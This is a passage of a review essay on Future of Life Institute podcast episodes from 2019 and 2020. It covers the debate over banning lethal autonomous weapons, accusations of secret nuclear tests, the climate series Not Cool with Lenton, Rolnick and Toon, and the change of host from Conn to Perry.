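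Tegmark used the occasion to argue for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He said Meselson had drawn a clear red line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of biology, and that this should inspire people who want "a similar red line" for AI.

Tegmark had already compared autonomous weapons to biological ones when talking to Meselson during the podcast. Supporters of autonomous weapons praise them for being cheap, Tegmark said, which was Meselson's objection to anthrax. Critics who say nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons could have said the same about the ban on biological weapons. Stigma can also help enforce a ban. Tegmark thought that anyone who secretly tried to make biological weapons at his university, MIT, would struggle to recruit even one biology student.

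Meselson agreed about stigma, and about the harm a terrorist could do with even one autonomous weapon. But he doubted that a ban was possible, because armed forces wanted autonomous weapons and had never wanted biological ones. He also saw no clear break between fists, arrows, bullets, drones and autonomous weapons, whereas he considered poison and disease different. Gronlund reported Tegmark's comparison but not these doubts.

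Verification is a problem for the comparison too. Meselson's idea of punishing a country for one hidden weapon works if inspectors can recognise the weapon. A bomb full of anthrax is clearly illegal, but a drone that needs a person's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could remove that requirement with a software update. The argument about cheapness still holds despite these problems, at least for countries that already have expensive armies.

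### The case for a ban, from inside the UN

Conn recorded Future of Life Institute's *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Geneva, at a UN meeting on these weapons that she was attending on FLI's behalf. She told listeners that she wanted to explain "why we want to see a ban". FLI had been campaigning for some time. As the notes to Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* report, more than 200 organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed its pledge not to help develop or use such weapons. Conn's four guests all supported a ban, for different reasons:

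- Emilia Javorsky, a physician who founded Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, feared weapons that could pick out a group of people and kill them in large numbers. She found it absurd that doctors insist on human judgement when AI helps to treat patients while governments consider doing without it when AI kills.
- Ray Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, expected the weapons to inherit human prejudices about race, sex and religious dress. Some autistic people were already worried that facial recognition software would misread their expressions.
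- Rasha Abdul Rahim, of Amnesty International, thought police would use the weapons as well as armies. Companies were already selling remote-controlled machines for crowd control. Police officers must try talking before they use force, and she doubted that a machine could judge how far to go.
- Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, doubted that a machine could tell soldiers from civilians or weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. If it committed a war crime, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

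Conn's greatest fear was anonymous assassination with a drone the size and price of a smartphone. The Future of Life Institute also posted a long list of arguments for listeners to choose from. One was the risk of an AI arms race, a phrase that Toner and Kania would criticise on the show in August.

Better technology might resolve some of these objections, such as the risk that a machine mistakes a farmer for a soldier, but it would strengthen others by making assassination and ethnic targeting easier. Docherty made a similar point when she said that the arguments together convinced her more than any single one, since an engineer who solved the legal problems would still face the moral ones.

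Nobody on the episode defended autonomous weapons, and Conn said it was "a little bit mind boggling" that anyone still did. But there is a serious argument for them, summarized in the notes to Brave New Planet's *Killer Robots and the Future of War* (2020), that they might reduce casualties and protect civilians. A frightened soldier may shoot at a sudden movement, while a machine can wait because it has no life to lose. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Abdul Rahim objected that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, so letting it kill violates human dignity even if it performs well. Conn did not ask the hard question of how many extra deaths that principle would justify.

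Conn asked Docherty why the world needs a new treaty if existing law may already forbid autonomous weapons. Docherty said a treaty would settle arguments about interpretation, cover development and production as well as use, and create a stigma that might influence countries outside it. It would also have to define "meaningful human control", the standard most campaigners want. Docherty suggested that operators should have enough information to decide, that the weapon should be predictable, and that it should not act too far from them in time or distance.

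Javorsky thought the world had until about the end of 2019 to prevent an arms race. Almost seven years later, on 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the Geneva talks, agreed to work on an international instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries rejected the word "negotiate" and accepted only "elaborate". Most wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision needed consensus. In *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Stanciuc (2026) treated the outcome as a delay until 2028 and wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

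Campaigners were disappointed. The director of the Stop Killer Robots coalition said armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology. Javorsky and Docherty had both hoped it would be banned before anyone used it, but it is probably too late for that now.

### Could countries be testing nuclear weapons in secret?

Conn's June episode was the only monthly episode of 2019 about nuclear weapons policy. No episode that year was devoted to AI in nuclear forces, which she had covered in September 2018. She discussed nuclear winter on *Not Cool* instead, in an autumn interview with Brian Toon.

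Future of Life Institute's *Is Nuclear Weapons Testing Back on the Horizon?* (2019) discussed an accusation made in late May 2019 by Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. He said that Russia was probably breaking the "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any nuclear explosion, however small. He was more cautious about China, saying that it might be preparing to use its test site all year round and that its secrecy raised questions.

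The standard comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear test explosions. It cannot enter into force until certain countries ratify it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

Conn's guests were Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute, and Alex Bell, a former State Department adviser at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Neither believed Ashley. Bell pointed out that the State Department normally handles such accusations and had made no formal statement. Lewis recalled that American officials had accused Russia of a secret test in 1997 over what turned out to be an undersea earthquake. He suspected that some of the accusers wanted the United States to start testing again. Even if they did, that does not show the accusation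 was false, and Lewis admitted it could be true.

The treaty's monitoring system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Lewis said the system could detect explosions down to about 1,000 tons of conventional explosive, and often smaller ones. But the tests in question might be equivalent to 100 kilograms at most, 10,000 times less, and he said nobody would notice one without a seismic station right next to it. Once the treaty is in force, a country can ask for an on-site inspection. Both guests found it odd that the people most worried about cheating opposed the treaty that would let inspectors look for it.

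They also thought a ban favoured the United States. It had carried out far more tests than anyone else, and its laboratories could use the results and the world's best computers to keep its warheads working. Other countries would learn more from new tests than it would, and Bell was sure that if the United States resumed testing, everyone would. This is a good argument to give a sceptical senator, but it is awkward to give the rest of the world, because it presents the ban as a way to preserve American superiority. Bell explained that countries without nuclear weapons had agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 partly in return for a test ban, which they saw as a step towards disarmament.

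The accusations have since become more specific. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, describes a US accusation that China conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, a year after the episode. Monitoring data are inconclusive. Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Lewis told Conn that the United States had an "awful track record" of judging Chinese tests, and the new case has neither confirmed nor refuted his doubts.

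It has drawn attention to a weakness that he and Bell did not discuss. A country can "decouple" a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which reduces the shaking in the surrounding rock, so even a fairly large explosion may look small. In late September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground. The official purpose was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the kind of hidden test China is accused of conducting.

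New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In 2019, Bell advised talking to the Russians "instead of about them". American officials are now trying something similar with China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. If China agrees, the visits could provide some of the access that the test-ban treaty would have guaranteed.

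## How did the show turn to climate change and pass to a new host?

Conn devoted two monthly episodes to climate change in 2019. In April she asked how warming affects everyday life, and in August whether it could help to end civilisation. She then spent the autumn on *Not Cool*.

### Bad sleep, bad moods and short memories

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Unexpected Side Effects of Climate Change*, Conn talked to Fran Moore, who studies the economics of climate change at the University of California, Davis, and Nick Obradovich, a political scientist at the MIT Media Lab. They had worked together on how quickly people get used to strange weather. They and their colleagues searched billions of tweets for those posted about the weather between March 2014 and the end of 2016, and matched these to local temperature records going back to 1980.

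People tweeted more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. But if the same unusual temperatures returned several years in a row, people stopped remarking on them. Moore's best estimate was that people judge what is normal by the last two to eight years.

People might have gone quiet because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To check, the researchers measured mood from the wording of tweets and found that very hot and very cold weather still made people unhappy after they had stopped talking about it. Moore called this "the worst of both worlds". Conn asked whether Twitter had limitations as a source, but neither guest really answered. An obvious limitation is that people who tweet about the weather are not a random sample of the public.

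Obradovich had also looked for effects that economists had missed:

- **Mood:** Moore said that a very hot day makes people miserable in much the same way as a Monday.
- **Sleep:** Americans reported more bad nights when the nights were warmer. Air conditioning helps, but it adds to emissions if the electricity comes from fossil fuels.
- **Exercise:** In a decade of survey data from over a million Americans, people were most active at about 84°F (29°C), so warmer winters might do them some good.
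- **Public safety:** Police made fewer traffic stops in hot weather, although fatal crashes and crime increased. Food inspectors made fewer visits, although they were more likely to find a violation when they did go.

These studies mostly measure how people react to a hot day or night, which may differ from how they would react to decades of warming. Obradovich acknowledged this. When he moved from San Diego to Boston, he expected to hardly go outside in winter, but he was soon running in the cold.

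His study of elections had the most worrying implications. He compared results from several countries with temperatures in the year before each vote, and found that incumbents were more likely to lose after an unusually warm year, especially in hot places. Voters might be punishing governments that handled heatwaves and crop losses badly, or they might feel worse and blame whoever was in office. Either way, politicians who expect to lose have less reason to plan 20 years ahead, as climate policy requires.

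Moore worked on the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration had put it at about $40. The models behind such estimates counted the effect on farming as a benefit of $2.70 per ton, because they assumed that most crops would do well in a warmer world. Using newer evidence on crops, Moore and her colleagues found a cost of $8.50 instead. Correcting that one item would add about $11 to the total. The total also included almost none of the effects Obradovich studied.

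Conn hoped that disasters, at least, would push people to act. Moore thought that nobody had tested this and that people who had just lost their homes might care more about rebuilding than about emissions.

### Is climate change an existential risk?

Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield thought other researchers had approached this question badly. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, Beard complained that different papers set the point of danger for civilisation at four, five or six degrees of warming, without enough research to support any of these figures. He also dismissed a widely read paper in which rising seas flood coastal nuclear reactors and wipe out humanity, because the seas would rise slowly enough for people to respond. More careful studies estimated deaths from heat or failed crops, but left out most of what societies might do in response.

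He and Belfield proposed working backwards, asking first what could destabilise a global civilisation and then whether climate change could cause it. They concentrated on ecosystems, politics, and supplies of food, water and energy. When ecosystems decline, people lose fish and pollinating insects. Food shortages can lead to riots and wars, and governments weakened by war are bad at protecting ecosystems. Belfield called this loop the "global systems death spiral".

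Beard had some evidence for the individual links. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University had connected many riots and civil wars to food shocks, and others had identified weak government as the best single predictor of biodiversity loss. But local examples do not show that the loop would continue until civilisation collapsed, since countries with good harvests can send food to those without. Beard acknowledged that they had chosen these three links largely because they or close colleagues had already studied them.

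Belfield also explained why a modern collapse might be worse than earlier ones, using his colleague Luke Kemp's image of a ladder with no rungs. When past societies collapsed, most people could go back to farming, but few could now. Beard had just taken his children to an agricultural museum, and he doubted that anyone could learn farming skills from a book.

The main objection to calling climate change an existential risk is that warming alone will not kill everyone, because people can move away from places that become too hot. Belfield agreed that the whole planet was unlikely to become too hot for people. He proposed asking whether climate change adds to existential risk in general, for example by making wars and pandemics more likely, instead of whether it is "an" existential risk.

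That is a good answer to anyone who studies each danger separately, but many bad things make war a little more likely, so it matters how much climate change adds. Neither guest gave an estimate. Beard called the threat credible, but conceded that nobody had yet found a convincing route from climate change to extinction. He took encouragement from the history of nuclear winter, which scientists described in 1983, about 40 years after physicists had started worrying about nuclear weapons.

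In the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), Perry called the Beard and Belfield interview the third most popular episode of the monthly podcast so far. That ranking is hard to reconcile with FLI's newsletter from two weeks later, which named two other episodes as the favourites of 2019.

### *Not Cool*

FLI introduced the new series in its *Not Cool Prologue* (2019) by saying that climate news kept getting worse while the solutions remained vague. It added that people can reduce their own carbon footprints without a science degree or a senior government job, whereas they would need one or the other to do much about AI, biotechnology or nuclear weapons.

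Conn gave a more personal reason in the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019). The climate news that spring had overwhelmed her, so she decided to interview five or six scientists in May and release an episode a week for part of the summer. The project grew to 26 episodes because every answer led to more questions.

Conn talked to Joanna Haigh about climate models, Alan Robock about cooling the planet artificially, Lindsay Getschel about national security, and the mayor of Boulder, Colorado, about what a city can do. Some guests disagreed with the prologue's emphasis on personal choices. In the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 25* (2019), the campaigner Mario Molina argued for holding corporations responsible before individuals.

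#### Tim Lenton on tipping points

Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 3* (2019) that a tipping point is where a little extra warming pushes part of the climate into a different state. Feedbacks inside the system then drive the change. He compared it to leaning back in a chair, which moves sluggishly near its balance point and then either returns upright or falls over.

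Some parts of the climate system would collapse very slowly. Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet sits on rock below sea level, and Lenton thought one section had already begun an irreversible retreat. If the rest followed, the sea would rise by just over three metres over hundreds of years, more than the roughly two metres London's flood defences can cope with.

The Indian monsoon, which more than a billion people depend on, could change from one year to the next, though Lenton was unsure whether the rains would get stronger or weaker. Warmer land should strengthen them, but air pollution, which blocks sunlight, had so far weakened them.

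Slowing recovery, like the chair's sluggishness, can give some warning. Suppose a forest takes five years to recover from one drought, eight from the next and fifteen from the one after that. It has recovered every time, but it is losing its ability to do so. Lenton and his colleagues had found such slowing before abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and in climate models. The method works best when pressure on a system builds slowly compared with how fast the system responds, so it is hard to use on slow systems such as ice sheets and ocean currents. Lenton also suspected that people would not be smart enough to act on a warning.

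Lenton wanted a high price on carbon dioxide and "positive tipping points" at which clean technology spreads by itself. Lenton (2025) warned in *Tipping Points*, a talk in Westminster, that three or four degrees of warming would probably trigger a change that made Britain less habitable. A month later, he discussed both negative and positive tipping points on Chatham House's *The Climate Briefing* (2025).

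#### Machine learning for the climate

Two October episodes brought the series closer to FLI's usual subject. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a report of nearly 100 pages by Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, had reviewed what their field could contribute. Its 22 authors included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Conn interviewed six of the others.

David Rolnick, the lead author, said on the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 16* that the report covered ways to cut emissions, ways to adapt, and tools to help individuals and societies act. Priya Donti wrote the chapter on electricity. Grid operators must constantly match supply to demand, and because wind and sunshine vary, they keep fossil-fuel plants ready as a backup. More accurate forecasts would let them keep fewer of those plants running.

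In the Future of Life Institute's *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning, Part 2*, Natasha Jaques suggested that people could use software to track their own emissions. She said that a flight emits "orders of magnitude more" than almost anything else a person does. A flight does emit that much more than a single drive to work, but a year of driving can easily match a long flight.

According to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, a computing journal published the report in February 2022, and Rolnick went on to co-found and chair the organisation Climate Change AI.

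#### Brian Toon on nuclear winter

Conn included nuclear winter because it "didn't seem right" to make a whole series about climate change without it. Her guest in the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 23* (2019) was Toon, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado and one of the five people who wrote the 1983 paper that had inspired Beard.

In a nuclear war, burning cities would send smoke high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years. If the United States and Russia used most of their weapons on cities, Toon expected temperatures in America's farming regions to stay below freezing for a couple of years. The world stores only a little over 60 days' worth of grain, so people would starve even in countries that no bomb had hit.

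To estimate the smoke from a war between India and Pakistan, his group assumes that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, the area that burned in Hiroshima, and about 11 tons of material per resident. At 20,000 people per square kilometre, one bomb would burn nearly 2.9 million tons.

The 11-ton figure is the weak point, because it comes from studies of European and Soviet-bloc cities in the 1980s, and Indians may own much less. Toon said it would be very embarrassing to walk around an Indian city trying to work out how much of it would burn.

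Scientists also do not know how high the smoke would rise. After a recent forest fire in Canada, sunlight warmed the soot and lifted the smoke from 12 to 20 kilometres in about a month, as nuclear winter researchers had predicted. The firebombing of cities in the Second World War is weaker evidence for nuclear winter, because the slight global cooling that followed could have been natural.

Toon told Conn that nobody had found anything wrong with the theory in several decades. He also said only his group of about 20 people was working on it, which makes the lack of known errors less reassuring.

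Conn asked why nobody should try to cool the planet this way. Toon said that, apart from the deaths, the cold would last only 10 or 15 years, and the carbon dioxide would still be there when it ended.

#### What Conn concluded

In the epilogue, Conn said the problems were bad but solvable, because alternatives to most fossil-fuel technologies already existed and the obstacle was a lack of political will. Tegmark had told her much the same about poverty a year earlier.

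She promised to move her money out of a credit union that supported fossil fuels, to buy an electric bike for the hills near her home, and to eat less meat. She was less sure what to do about flying, which her work often required. She also gave policy more credit than it got in the prologue, pointing out that she had wind-powered electricity and compost collection only because of decisions by her utility and her town.

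### From Conn to Perry

Perry had been hosting the monthly show since 31 October, but Conn did not mention this in the epilogue. She said only that she hoped to explore more climate questions, "though likely in other formats". Kumar had written in the 1 November newsletter that Conn was "transitioning out of her role", without giving a reason or saying whether the role was hosting or Conn's whole job at FLI.

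It is unclear whether Conn recorded anything for FLI in 2020. FLI does not mention her in its episode descriptions for June to December, but most of them name no host.

Conn usually chose a particular danger and asked specialists how it worked and what to do about it. She ended her interviews with Moore and Obradovich, Beard and Belfield, and Toon by asking what gave them hope. Perry told listeners in December that he wanted to discuss "avant garde subjects" related to risk and the wisdom needed to manage powerful technology. His first four monthly episodes were less practical than Conn's.

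Aguirre talked about his book *Cosmological Koans*, which uses Zen riddles to explore space, time and quantum physics. Stefan Schubert had studied how the public judges human extinction, a subject that would have suited Conn's show. The third episode introduced FLI's staff and their work. In the fourth, Harari and Tegmark discussed consciousness, morality, animal suffering and the role of myths, among other topics (Future of Life Institute, 2019). They spent less than two minutes of the hour on nuclear war.

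The two hosts had more in common as interviewers. Ian Rusconi, who produced the podcasts, praised both for pursuing technical details while explaining the jargon. As their colleague, he was not a neutral judge, but he had listened more closely than most people. He sometimes cut a conversation to half its length, so some of the show's clarity came from his editing.

In 2020 the feed included episodes on secular Buddhism, nonviolent communication and AI alignment. The ten episodes from July to December all lasted at least 72 minutes, much longer than Conn's usual 49. The show returned to climate change in September, when Kelly Wanser discussed brightening clouds to cool the planet and whether climate change is an existential risk.

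By October 2022, Gus Docker was the host. In *Brian Toon on nuclear winter, asteroids, volcanoes, and the future of humanity* (Docker, 2022), he interviewed Toon, who had already appeared on Conn's podcasts three times.
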